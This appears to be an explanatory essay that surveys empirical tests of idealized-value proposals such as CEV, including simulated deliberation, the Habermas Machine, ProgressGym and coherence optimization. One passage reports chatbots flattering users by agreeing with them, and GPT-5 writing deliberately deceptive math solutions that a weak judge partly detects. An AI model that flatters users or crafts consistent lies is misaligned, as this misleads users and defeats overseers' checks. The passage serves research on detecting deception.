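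Even a perfect election forecast would not entitle the predicted winner to take office. Similarly, an accurate simulation could be good evidence of what informed citizens would conclude, but it would not give anybody the right to act as if those citizens had decided. Leike replies that most people never sit on a real panel either, though he acknowledges that anyone could be selected for one. He would therefore leave important decisions to people and use simulations for the many small ones that no panel will ever consider.

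The criticism is more serious for some uses than for others. Yudkowsky does not claim such authority for CEV, so the lack of participation is not a special problem for CEV as an account of what people would want. It is a greater problem for a company that cites a simulated public to justify a controversial policy.

### What people have built so far

Leike thought that the models of 2023 were good enough for a prototype and that a small team could build one. Nobody seems to have published a working version of the whole proposal. The next posts on Leike's blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, covered other subjects, such as how to supervise models more capable than people. Nobody appears to have directly attempted all of CEV either, starting with real people's values and then extrapolating and combining them, though a small or unpublished attempt could easily go unnoticed.

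The closest work to Leike's third step is by Jarrett, Pîslar and Bakker (2025) at Google DeepMind. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, they fine-tuned language models to stand in for particular people in a process of finding consensus. They count a model as a good representative if the process reaches an equivalent outcome with the model in the person's place, which resembles Leike's preferred test. They found the approach feasible, but their models represent the preferences a person already has, so the idealizing would have to come from the discussion.

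Others propose using simulations to aid real deliberation. *The case for using generative AI to run deliberation simulations* (Rountree and Gastil, 2026) suggests using them to train human facilitators and to give policymakers quick advice when there is no time to convene a panel. This avoids most of the problem of authority, but the quick advice is useful only if the simulated citizens resemble real ones.

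### Ten minutes with a chatbot

Hewitt and colleagues had real citizens talk to a language model instead of to other participants, and tested whether this moved their opinions in the same direction as a deliberative poll. They chose deliberative polls as the standard for telling good influence from bad because people can accept the process as fair without agreeing on which way opinions should move.

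The comparison uses four American polls. The number of proposals from each comes from the full list in the supplement to *DeliberationBench*.

| Deliberative poll | Participants | Subject | Proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| America in One Room, 2019 | 523 | Taxes and benefits | 9 |
| America in One Room, 2021 | 962 | Climate and energy | 12 |
| America in One Room, 2022 | 582 | Voting | 8 |
| Meta Community Forum, 2023 | 393 | Rules for chatbots | 36 |

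In the new experiment, 4,088 Americans used a scale from 0 to 10 to rate proposals on one of 12 topics, talked to one of six models and rated the proposals again. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, xAI's Grok 4, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters of the participants were assigned to discuss their topic, and the rest were a control group who talked about travel. The topical conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

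| | Political proposals | Proposals about chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the change in a person's rating | 0.94 | 1.30 |
| People who said the conversation changed their views | 44.0% | 43.8% |
| Association with the polls, topic discussed | p = 0.02 | p = 0.01 |
| Association with the polls, travel discussed | p = 0.46 | p = 0.26 |

The first row counts movement in either direction. If one person goes up a point and another goes down one, the average size of the change is 1 point, but the group's average opinion stays the same. People also answer a little differently when asked the same question twice. The row therefore overstates how far the conversations moved public opinion.

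Hewitt and colleagues compared the conversations with the polls using the average change on each proposal, including its direction. Proposals that gained support in the polls tended to do better after the conversations too. The p-values, which are the probabilities of seeing an association at least this strong if there were no real one, were 0.02 and 0.01. These values make chance an unlikely explanation, but they do not measure how close the agreement was.

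Hewitt and colleagues attribute the association to discussing the topic, because they found none in the control group. That is plausible, but the control group had about a third as many people, so a real association would have been harder to detect there. Testing the difference between the groups directly would be more convincing than finding a significant result in one group and not in the other.

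The conversations did not bring people closer together. In the original polls, the spread of opinions (the standard deviation) fell by 0.13 points. After the conversations, it rose by 0.11 points on the political proposals and 0.10 on the chatbot proposals, although the difference from the control group could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The gap between the average Democrat and average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but did not change significantly after the conversations.

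One possible explanation is that the models flattered users by agreeing with them, as Hewitt and colleagues suggest. Another is that hearing a chatbot describe the other side's view differs from meeting someone who holds it. In either case, a conversation with a model may be a fair substitute for the briefing materials in a deliberative poll, but not for the other participants.

The six models had very similar effects. Only one of the 12 topics showed a difference between them at p = 0.01, and with 12 tests there is an 11% chance of at least one such result by luck. The models may have given people much the same information, or they may have shared a bias. Agreement with the polls is some evidence against a harmful bias, but the polls have their own weaknesses. Experts choose what goes into the briefing, and facts change, which is why Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration. They also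 warn that a model could move people away from the poll result by giving them better information than the poll did, and that their benchmark would penalize the model for this.

### A mediator that predicts votes

Better-informed people may still disagree, and CEV also has to find where their wishes cohere. Google DeepMind built a system for a modest version of that task. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) described its design and reconsidered its prospects.

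Up to five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts. The system combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election and shows the group the top drafts. The participants rank these, criticise the winner, and vote again on revised versions. Each question takes about 15 minutes.

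Suppose there are three drafts: lower the voting age (L), keep it at 18 (K), or try the lower age in local elections first (T). The system predicts these rankings:

| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | L | T | K |
| 2 | K | T | L |
| 1 | T | K | L |

Only one person ranks the trial first, but it wins because it beats each of the other two drafts by three votes to two. Counting only first choices would have left those two drafts tied for first.

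Both models learned from the responses of 2,110 participants in the United Kingdom. Groups endorsed the system's statements more than those of human mediators, who also took minutes rather than seconds to write them. Groups were less divided after the process than before it. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions by how many people held them, and the revised statements gave minority opinions somewhat more weight than that. These findings also held in a demographically representative British sample.

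One technical result is encouraging for Leike's proposal. The model that predicted rankings was fairly small and old, but it did better than a large general-purpose model because the researchers had trained it on people's actual rankings. Training on real people's responses can evidently improve predictions more than using a bigger model.

In *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), Flechtner objects that high approval does not show that anyone reasoned their way to common ground. In the voting-age example, the trial wins without any of the five changing their mind. The fall in division suggests that some participants did change their minds, but they never spoke to each other directly, and the result doesn't show whether they were persuaded by one another's reasons or by a well-worded statement.

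In their 2026 assessment, Tessler and colleagues conclude that the system should make proposals for people to accept or reject, and should not make binding policy by itself. The original system deliberately left out giving people reliable information, so it had no equivalent of "knew more". They warn that its predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, and that participants could misstate their opinions to influence the result. In large groups, the search for approval might produce bland statements. Nobody knows whether people would take part in good faith if the outcome mattered politically.

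They also suggest a way to scale up. A thousand residents could form 100 tables of ten, and the system could look for common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and finally among the ten groups. This would be easier to inspect than one enormous summary, but it could distort the result. If six votes out of ten were enough at each level, a statement could succeed with the support of only 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 of the 1,000 residents. The actual system combines full rankings and takes criticism into account, so it might avoid this outcome, but results from groups of five can't show whether it would.

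### Simulated citizens compared with real ones

Jang and colleagues went further by replacing every participant in the Shin-Kori poll with a language model. They used six models, and for each one they created 498 simulated citizens, each with the age, sex, province, occupation and party of a real person who had answered the first survey. The simulated citizens read summaries of both sides' arguments, then debated in groups of six for three rounds.

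The table shows the percentage who wanted to resume construction, among those who chose a side.

| | Before information | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% |
| Range across all six models | 28.7–89.0% | 34.0–63.3% | 30.6–49.1% |

All six simulations wrongly ended with a majority for halting construction. Their predictions of the final result were off by 10 to 29 points, whereas a prediction that the panel would not change its mind would have been off by 2.2 points.

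When asked directly, the models could correctly state how the real poll had ended, but recall of the outcome does not explain their errors. Replacing the plant's name with a fictional one brought no model more than 2 points closer to the panel. Telling the simulated citizens how their real counterparts had first answered helped, mostly because they kept the side they had been given.

Jang and colleagues also ran a version in which each simulated citizen saw only their own earlier contributions. The final percentages differed from those of the debates by at most 9 points. Much of the change in positions therefore did not depend on hearing from others. In another test, the simulated citizens read an argument against their current position. Between 81% and 93% switched sides when the argument was labelled as their own earlier statement. In all six models, fewer switched when it was labelled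 as a fellow participant's than when it had no label. Bringing real people together to deliberate would have little point if they behaved this way.

Simulated citizens may also be too similar. In a separate test with Korean national surveys, Jang and colleagues compared respondents of the same sex, age group, education and region. Two real respondents from the same category chose the same pair of options 4 to 8% of the time, while two simulated ones did so 46 to 47% of the time.

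Flechtner found a similar lack of variety in 1,980 runs on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. Each run had five participants, played by models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. In two thirds of the runs, the participants deliberated between two surveys, and in the rest they answered the survey twice without deliberating.

Flechtner used the Deliberative Reason Index to measure whether deliberation had improved the group's reasoning. For each pair of participants, the index compares how similar their reasons are with how similar their policy preferences are. The score falls if two people share all their reasons about a new bridge but rank the options in opposite orders, but not if they disagree about both. A group can therefore score well while its members still disagree, as long as their reasons and preferences are consistently connected.

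| | Human groups | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of discussion, from 0 to 4 | 2.98 | 2.94 |
| Gain in the Deliberative Reason Index | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Diversity of views at the start | 18.8 | 6.5 |
| Change in diversity | −1.21 | +0.26 |

The last three figures for the models come from runs whose instructions explained what good deliberation involves. The models' discussions were as respectful and well argued as human ones, but the index rose less than a third as much as it did for people, and the margin of error for that gain included zero. The models did best on a practical question about a bridge and got worse on some ethical ones, such as how to regulate begging.

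A group of five identical participants would get a perfect score on the index without any discussion, so a high score means little unless the group is diverse. Flechtner therefore gave the models distinct viewpoints taken from real participants' answers. In 60 runs, this raised initial diversity to 27.7, well above the human level, but the index still did not improve. The models came to agree more about reasons but not about policies, whereas in the human groups agreement on policies rose more. This was a small pilot with three topics and two models, but it suggests that diverse viewpoints alone are not enough to improve the score.

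These results are a serious problem for anyone who wants to ask an ordinary language model what an informed public would think. They are less damaging to Leike's proposal, because neither study trained its models on recorded deliberations. Jang and colleagues gave each simulated citizen five facts about a person, while Leike wanted a page or two in that person's own words. Their simulated debates were also much less extensive than the real three-day session, which had moderators and experts. Training on recordings might well correct the simulated citizens' starting opinions. I find it harder to predict whether the training would also teach a model when a particular person would yield to someone else's argument, which is what the simulation most needs to get right.

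### Is informed opinion a stage of idealized opinion?

Deliberative polls and their simulated relatives each cover some of what CEV asks for.

| CEV's condition | Deliberative poll | Leike's proposal | Habermas Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew more | Briefing and experts | AI assistants | Left out |
| Thought faster | A few days | As much simulated time as the budget allows | About 15 minutes |
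| Were more the people we wished we were | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Had grown up farther together | Small-group discussion | Simulated discussion | Contact only through the group statement |
| Wishes cohere | Not required | Compromise or vote | Predicted and real votes |

The first two rows differ from CEV mainly in degree. A citizen who changes their mind about a reactor after learning how it works makes the same kind of correction Fred made with the boxes, and more information would take that correction further.

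The third row is a difference in kind. As Arbital describes it, CEV would also give people better self-control or the ability to modify themselves. A deliberative poll does not change participants in these ways. If Fred took part in one on the death penalty, he would leave knowing more facts but perhaps hating Steve just as much. The second survey would record his opinion, but not whether he wished he were less hateful.

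The knowledge and arguments available at the time also limit an informed opinion. Suppose someone had held a deliberative poll on interracial marriage in America in 1800. The organisers would have balanced the briefing between views that seemed reasonable then, and the experts would have shared many of the participants' prejudices. The panel would probably have ended up better informed but still opposed to interracial marriage, and more days of the same discussion might not have helped much.

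A deliberative poll can't show where people's values would eventually settle, but it might show which way they would move. Researchers could test this by bringing the same panel back after a month and again after a year, with new information each time. If opinions kept moving the same way, the first change would help predict later ones. If they often reversed, even a perfect simulation of a weekend's deliberation would be a poor guide to longer reflection.

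Leike deliberately stops at informed opinion. If people's values changed, developers would record new deliberations and train the model again. The model would then follow moral progress as people make it instead of predicting it. Leike considers this a drawback, but some people may prefer it to being governed by a forecast of values they don't yet hold.

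## Language models that pursue coherence or extend past moral change

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) want language models to learn how values changed in the past and to anticipate the next change, whereas Leike's model would follow moral change. They worry that a model trained on today's preferences will repeat today's moral mistakes to a great many users, making them harder to outgrow. They call this value lock-in.

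### Nine centuries of stand-ins

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues gathered 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, including books, newspapers, speeches and legal documents, nearly all in English. For each of the nine centuries, they trained two versions of Meta's Llama 3 model, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on that century's text. The 18 resulting models stand in for people of the time. The researchers represented each model's values as 19 numbers, using a questionnaire with 5,104 questions on matters such as deception and loyalty to one's group.

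A separate model plays the AI and moves through the centuries one at a time. In the Follow task, its values should match those of the current century. In the Predict task, its values should resemble those of later centuries, which it has not yet seen. In the Coevolve task, the simulated people also learn from the AI's answers, and the score measures how closely the people's values come to resemble those of later centuries.

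The simplest method trains the AI on the current century's preferences. Extrapolation instead uses a formula to forecast the answer to each question from past answers, then trains the AI on the forecast. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter models trained with direct preference optimization, a common method that uses pairs of better and worse answers.

| Training target | Follow (maximum 8) | Predict (maximum 45) | Coevolve (maximum 45) |
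|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 7.03 | 31.68 | 36.65 |
| First-order forecast, one century ahead | 6.95 | 31.33 | 36.54 |
| Second-order forecast, two centuries ahead | 6.68 | 30.07 | 38.96 |

Extrapolation did slightly worse than following the present at prediction, the task it was designed for. It did better with reinforcement learning from human feedback as the training method instead (29.5 against 23.3), but that method sometimes left the models unable to follow instructions. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues call the results exploratory and far from conclusive.

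The scores also overstate how similar the lists of values are. They are cosine similarities, which depend on the angle between two lists, and because none of the 19 numbers is negative, even quite different lists can score high. With only two values, a model with 0.6 for honesty and 0.4 for loyalty has a similarity of 0.92 to a model with those numbers reversed. The best average in the Follow task was 0.88 (7.03 ÷ 8).

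The medieval models may also reflect medieval thought only weakly. Llama 3 was trained on modern internet text before it was trained on anything from the 13th century, and another modern model had cleaned up the old texts and put them into modern English. Asked about God and the King, the 13th-century model replied in part: "In many monarchies, the King is often considered to be appointed by God". A subject of Henry III is unlikely to have put it that way. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues list the weak reflection of historical trends as one of their limitations, and they later trained a second set of models to improve on it.

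### Why a forecast is not an improvement

Better historical models would not remove a more basic difficulty, which a small example brings out. Suppose a society approves of slavery in one century and condemns it in the next two. If we write approval as −1 and condemnation as +1, its record is −1, +1, +1. According to the theorem that Qiu, Zhang and colleagues prove about their method, the second-order forecast for two centuries ahead is

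6 × (this century) − 8 × (last century) + 3 × (the century before) = 6 − 8 − 3 = −5

The formula fits a curve through the three points, and the curve has already turned back down. The program would therefore give the AI five copies of a training example in favour of slavery. (Their definition of the method differs slightly from the theorem and would fit a straight line through the last two centuries, which forecasts no change.)

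A better formula would avoid this absurdity, but it would still use only the record of answers. Two societies could have identical records even if one gave up slavery because people came to see the enslaved as their equals, and the other because machines became cheaper. Any extrapolation from those records must make the same forecast for both, although only the first society has learned something that should also change how it treats, say, prisoners of war. When Fred corrects his belief about the boxes, he has a reason for the change, and he can use that reason to work out what else to revise.

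The scoring has a similar gap, because Qiu, Zhang and colleagues deliberately make no assumption about which direction counts as progress. The AI scores well for resembling later centuries, whatever people believed then. A 15th-century AI that predicted growing acceptance of racial slavery would gain points for it.

Extending a trend in existing answers also cannot produce a new moral concept. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues consider this a fundamental problem, since new concepts seem to have driven much of past moral change, and they suggest that AI might instead help with moral reasoning. Tianyi Qiu, the project's leader, has since worked on a theory that comes closer to that idea.

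### Answering again until the answers fit

Several methods make language models more accurate without giving them any correct answers. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that these methods all do roughly the same thing, which is to look for the set of answers that fit together best.

They consider a complete set of answers, one for each question on a list, and define its coherence as

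log₂ P(answer 1) + log₂ P(answer 2, given answer 1) + log₂ P(answer 3, given answers 1 and 2) + …

The probabilities come from the language model. Coherence is never above zero, and it is high when each answer is easy to predict from the others. The order of the questions makes no difference for an ideal reasoner, but this is only approximately true of real language models. Without its minus sign, coherence is the number of bits needed to write the answers down. A few patterns can therefore generate a coherent set, much as a few principles imply many judgments in the formal model of reflective equilibrium.

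In their example, a model assigns a 30% probability to someone putting mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The remaining 70% is split equally among four other combinations, such as mustard on the burger and ketchup on the fries. Mustard and "other" are the most likely choices for burgers, at 35% each. But the most coherent pair of answers is mayonnaise for both, because its 30% probability is higher than the 17.5% for any other combination.

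With more than a few questions, nobody could compare every possible set of answers. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical method:

1. Start with any set of answers.
2. Pick a question at random and delete its answer.
3. Show the model all the other questions and answers, and have it answer the deleted question again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.

A setting like temperature controls how strongly the model favours its most likely answer. Debate between two copies of a model is a special case with only two questions, why a claim is right and why it is wrong. Each copy revises its argument in response to the other's.

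Qiu, Ismail and colleagues describe reflective equilibrium as a possible end state of this process, and present their work as a version that can learn and handle ordinary language. Their process does resemble reflective equilibrium, but it differs in two ways that matter for values. Their measure does not separate principles from judgments, which was Beisbart and colleagues' complaint about earlier models of coherence. It also contains nothing like faithfulness. They prove that, under mild conditions, the process ends up sampling from the same distribution whatever the first answers were, so the language model's probabilities alone determine the eventual distribution. Freivogel's reasoners, by contrast, could reach different equilibria from different starting points.

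### What the theory guarantees

The theoretical claim concerns a mixed case in which somebody knows the right answers to N of the questions. Suppose we choose the set of answers that does best on a combination of accuracy on those N questions and coherence. With probability 1 − δ, its accuracy over all the questions is then at least

1 − √((2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) ÷ N), where G = 1.44 − 2 × (coherence of the right answers)

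With 10,000 known answers and δ = 0.05, the guarantee is about 80% accuracy if the right answers have a coherence of −100, but only 37% if they have a coherence of −1,000. The guarantee is stronger when the model assigns the right answers a higher probability. The main theorem builds on this to show that, among methods that penalise long descriptions, the best guarantee of this kind comes from using the model whose probabilities are closest to those of the process that produces the right answers. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues take this as a reason to use a pretrained language model. They stress that a method with the best worst-case guarantee may not be the best in practice, and that they have not compared theirs directly with rival methods.

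N is the most important term in the formula for idealized-value proposals, because the guarantee needs questions with known right answers. These proposals exist because nobody has a list of such questions for values. In their experiments, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues optimised coherence alone, without such a list. They conjecture that this can be equivalent to using one because the pretrained model has already absorbed its training data, but they have only an informal argument.

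### Arithmetic, deception and photosynthesis

The main experiment used Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, on school arithmetic problems. In each of 100 runs, the model answered 100 problems and then revised its answers over 40 rounds. When it kept a quarter of the answers each round and replaced the rest, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. A second set of runs also tested the model on 200 problems that were not part of the revision. Accuracy on these rose from about 30% to between 38% and 40%, depending on how many answers the model kept.

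This is good evidence that the process can help with arithmetic, but it may mostly have recovered an ability that the model already had and was failing to use. Meta reports 44.4% for the same model on this test, although it used different prompts, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

In another experiment, GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to groups of about five related problems in advanced mathematics, as well as deceptive solutions meant to be wrong but convincing. A judge model with only 0.6 billion parameters assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions than to the honest ones. But showing the judge a group of solutions together raised their probability more when they were honest. A weak judge can apparently detect some lies by their poor fit with related material, even if it can't follow the mathematics. However, GPT-5 was lying on request, and a model with its own reasons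 to deceive might make its lies more consistent.

The result most relevant to values is in an appendix. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 12 scientific questions and 4 emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost a job, and revised its answers for 2,048 rounds. The emotional answers stayed roughly the same, while the scientific ones drifted towards them. By the end, the model described photosynthesis as "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The answers had become more coherent by the model's own measure. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues admit that they picked the set-up in which the effect was clearest, and two others gave less consistent results.

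### From arithmetic to values

Coherence helps with arithmetic because independent mistakes seldom fit together. If a model answers that 17 × 6 is 102 and that 17 × 12 is 204, the two answers support each other. But moral mistakes often do fit together. For example, the judgments that women should not vote and that they should not own property support each other about as well as those two answers do.

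The sauces point to a related problem. Suppose a model answers ten yes-or-no moral questions by drawing on a population in which 1% belong to a sect with a fixed answer to each. The other 99% decide each question independently and are equally likely to say yes or no. Any particular combination of answers then has a probability of 0.99 ÷ 1,024, or about 0.1%, except the sect's, which has about 1.1%. The sect's combination is the most coherent by a factor of eleven, although almost nobody accepts it. Real people's answers are far from independent, which would shrink this advantage, but any group with a strict enough doctrine would still have some of it.

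Qiu, Ismail and colleagues consider the objection that their method would find belief systems that are coherent but false. They reply that a pretrained model contains so much knowledge that false systems usually conflict with some of it. They add that mistaken ideologies, such as the defence of slavery, almost always turn out to be inconsistent with new observations, and they give the idea of universal human rights as one such observation. The reply is strong for conspiracy theories, whose believers have to explain away many facts. It is much weaker for slavery, because universal human rights are a moral principle that defenders of slavery could reject, and many did. Rejecting the principle would have made their views just as consistent as rejecting slavery would have.

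Greater accuracy at arithmetic is therefore little evidence about values in general, though it might be evidence about one kind of moral error. If a model approves of an act but condemns it when only the wording of the description changes, its errors probably scatter as they do in arithmetic, so revision should reduce them.

Researchers could also test the claim about slavery. *ProgressGym*'s historical models are public, so somebody could run the process on the 18th-century model and see whether its answers turn against slavery. A positive result would be hard to trust because the model is built on Llama 3, whose training data includes text about slavery's abolition. A model trained only on text from before 1800 would be a fairer test, if there is enough such text to train a capable one.

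### An analogy with the stages of training

In *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, Brophy (2025) finds wide reflective equilibrium, which includes background theories, in the ordinary training of commercial models. Brophy focuses mostly on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to criticise and revise its answers according to a written list of principles called a constitution.

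| Wide reflective equilibrium | What corresponds to it in training |
|---|---|
| Initial judgments | Raw text from books and the internet |
| Considered judgments | People's rankings of answers, selected examples, first drafts of a constitution |
| Moral principles | The principles in a constitution, the model's learned behaviour |
| Background theories | Ethics, law and science, but also constitutions and system prompts |

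Brophy's paper reports no experiments. Its case study is a four-phase plan for drafting and revising a constitution, and its technical mechanisms, such as a score for how well a model's verdicts fit its principles, are proposals. The table's mapping is also too loose to predict much, because the constitution appears in three of the four rows. If a model's answer conflicts with its constitution, the table does not show whether a judgment conflicts with a principle, a principle with a theory, or one principle with another.

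Brophy acknowledges that the analogy has limits. The designers do the reflecting, not the model, and they mostly want compliant behaviour rather than justified beliefs. Constitutions also tend to stay fixed during training, whereas in reflective equilibrium a hard case can overturn a principle. The most useful part of the paper is its suggestion that repeated conflicts between verdicts and principles should trigger a review of the constitution. A developer could test this by training one model with a fixed constitution and another with a revisable one, then asking people which model's verdicts they endorse on new cases.

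### Do the models have preferences to start from?

Both the analogy and the sampling process assume that a model has values orderly enough to refine. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues found strong signs of such order in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a ceramic coffee mug", and had 23 models choose between pairs. They presented each pair to a model 20 times, ten in each order, so that any tendency to pick the first option would cancel out.

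They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with an average μ and a spread σ. If Φ is the cumulative normal curve, the model should choose x over y with probability

Φ((μ of x − μ of y) ÷ √(σ² of x + σ² of y))

For example, if the averages are 1 and 0 and both spreads are 1, the model should choose x 76% of the time. If a model's choices were erratic, no set of utilities would predict choices left out of the fitting. GPT-4o's utilities predicted 92.0% of those choices, compared with 50.3% for a program that chose at random. Circular preferences became rarer in larger models and fell below 1% in the largest.

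*Incoherent Values?* (2026) describes a more demanding test, which varies one property of an outcome in small steps. The paper turned each of 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues into a ladder of seven versions. The ladder for "A human is happy for ten minutes" runs from a faint flicker of contentment to the most intense happiness of the person's life. When models compared two rungs of the same ladder, they chose the higher one 97.3% of the time. The models then compared every rung with a fixed alternative, such as saving one alligator from death. The chance of choosing the human's happiness over the alligator should never fall as the happiness becomes more intense. For one model, GLM-4.5 Hybrid, it fell twice, including at the top rung. Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the comparisons passed this test.

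The two results conflict less than they seem to. A test with mugs, money and survival mostly compares outcomes that are far apart in value, so a rough ordering is enough to predict the choice. Neighbouring rungs are close in value, so small irregularities show. *Incoherent Values?* itself reports that a curve that never falls fits the models' choices well (R² of 0.932, where 1 is a perfect fit). Some of the falls may also be due to chance. With 20 trials per rung, as in the alligator example, a model with a true 90% chance of choosing each of two neighbouring rungs would choose the higher one less often in about 39% of comparisons. On this evidence, large models have broadly ordered preferences, with considerable inconsistency between options that are close in value.

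The studies disagree more clearly about what produces the order. Mazeika and colleagues found that it increases with model size. In *Incoherent Values?*, however, GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% and 58.6% of the comparisons in its two configurations, while the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini passed 54.1% and 74.3%. Later training seems to matter more than size. GLM-4.5 passed 10.1% as a base model, which has learned to continue text but not to act as an assistant, and more than 70% after further training. The authors take this to support the view that a base model is a mixture of many possible characters and that later training selects among them.

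That complicates applying coherence optimization to values. In a small comparison of model types, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues found that coherence tracked answer quality best when base models supplied the probabilities, and worst when models trained on human preferences did. If base models contain many characters, making their moral answers coherent may amount to choosing one of them. The sect and the photosynthesis answers suggest that the chosen character could be unrepresentative.

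Both studies of preferences also rely on forced choices between two options. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) criticise this format in *Mind the Gap* because the way researchers ask affects the gap between the values a model endorses and the choices it makes in context. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2026) reports only a weak correlation between the value preferences that five small models expressed in short answers and in long ones. Anyone idealizing a model's values would first have to decide which of its answers to start from.

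### From a model's answers to a person's

Unlike the simulations of reflective equilibrium, a run on a language model doesn't need a list of sentences and logical links drawn up in advance. The model can write a principle that nobody gave it, such as the distinction between killing as a means and killing as a side effect. However, nobody can check the reasons for a change step by step, as one can with the reasoner in case C.

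Such a run can also expose a fault in a standard of reflection, even if the model doesn't resemble a human being. Someone who thought hard about both photosynthesis and a friend's lost job would have no reason to discuss them in the same tone. If coherence optimization rewards the same tone for both, its measure of coherence differs from what people look for when they try to make their views fit together.

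It is much harder to infer where human reflection leads from a successful run. The starting values belong to no one in particular, the process gradually loses even those, and the model has no experience outside the text that could show a principle to be unbearable in practice. A model trained on what people wrote after they changed their minds may also reproduce their conclusions without following a similar line of reasoning. The same may be true of models that imitate group discussions.

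An experiment with people could avoid some of these problems. Researchers could ask each participant for fifty moral judgments and have a model revise the few that fit worst with the rest. The participant would then see these revisions mixed with an equal number of arbitrary ones and say which they accept, both immediately and a month later. If participants accepted far more of the model's revisions than of the arbitrary ones both times, the model's standard of coherence would bear some relation to theirs.

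## Whether a definition should have to come with a runnable version

Nobody seems to have run that experiment, or most of the small tests that would suit MetaEthical.AI, QACI or Leike's simulated public. This counts against the proposals only under the strong version of the demand, which treats the lack of a toy version as a point against a definition.

### What a run adds to a careful reading

Yudkowsky's Arbital article *unbounded analysis* mostly defends definitions that no computer could run, but it also contains a good example of why people ask for code. Someone claims that an ideal chess program should choose the move with the greatest "ideal goodness", and writes this quantity as a symbol so that the theory looks formal. A programmer who sets out to build it easily writes the code to display the board and read the opponent's moves, using random numbers as a placeholder for goodness.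 When only the module that calculates goodness is missing, the programmer realises that nobody explained how to calculate it.

This argument assumes that programming a definition exposes steps its author skipped without noticing, because a computer can't carry out a missing step. Reflective equilibrium acquired its three weights this way. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman (2020), in *The Computational Philosophy*, add that writing simulations trains philosophers to notice ambiguities and unstated assumptions. They think it can be worth doing even if the simulation never appears in the published argument.

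The best reply comes from the chess example, where the programmer found the gap while trying to write the module, not while running it. Yudkowsky thinks that people who have learned to recognise this kind of failure could find the gap faster at a whiteboard. He is probably right about missing steps, but mistaken steps are harder to see. Automated tests found bugs in MetaEthical.AI after Ku could find no more gaps in it, although most of the bugs were minor.

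A working example can also prove that a set of requirements is consistent, as Beisbart and colleagues did for their version of reflective equilibrium. This argument assumes that the example contains everything that could cause a contradiction. Majority voting shows how that assumption can fail. Three voters comparing two options always produce a winner, so a programmer who tested the rule only on pairs would think it worked. With three options, suppose one voter ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and another C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so the group has no ranking.

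Running a scheme can reveal behaviour that nobody predicted. In the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, two groups of agents start at random places on a grid, and an agent moves if fewer than about 30% of its neighbours belong to its own group. The rule doesn't require segregation, but the grid soon separates into blocks of one group or the other. This argument for a runnable version assumes that people are bad at predicting what many interacting rules will do, which is hard to dispute. The usual reply is that the surprising behaviour may come from the model's simplifications and not from the scheme it represents.

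*Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016) offers a way to judge how serious this problem is. A model of the solar system with only the sun and one planet is false, but Newton's mechanics explains why leaving out the other planets does little harm and how to add them. Reutlinger and colleagues call such a model "embedded". Schelling's model is "autonomous", because no well-confirmed theory tells us what would happen if we added incomes or house prices. They argue that embedded models can explain how something actually happens, while some autonomous models explain only how it could happen.

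The toy versions of idealized-value proposals are all autonomous, meaning that they aren't based on a well-confirmed theory, because there is no such theory of how people's values change as they learn and reflect. This limits what we can infer from them, but showing that something is possible is enough to refute a claim that it never happens. For example, if two simulated reasoners start with the same views and end up disagreeing, then a shared starting point doesn't guarantee agreement, though we can't infer from this how often real people would disagree.

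Finally, a run gives critics something to test, but so does a precise definition on its own. People can often find missing steps before a program runs, and they can prove consistency on paper. Only the argument from surprising behaviour depends on running the program, and it applies mainly to schemes with too many interacting parts for anyone to follow by hand.

### A definition can be right before anyone can use it

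In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess. Wheels and gears can carry out a calculation, he wrote, because each step follows from the one before, but "no one move in chess necessarily follows upon any one other". In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a machine could play perfectly, by following every legal sequence of moves to the end of the game and choosing accordingly. The rules ensure that every game ends, so the search is finite, but no real computer could complete it. Deep Blue beat the world champion 47 years later, and that required several new ideas.

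Yudkowsky uses this history to defend what he calls unbounded analysis, the study of programs like Shannon's. Shannon was decades away from a strong chess program, but unlike Poe he understood what the program had to do. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who can't solve a problem even with unlimited computing power is confused about the problem itself.

This supports the main argument against the strong demand, which is that defining success is a separate task from achieving it and can be finished long before. A critic in 1950 who required a definition of perfect chess play to come with a strong chess program would have rejected a correct definition.

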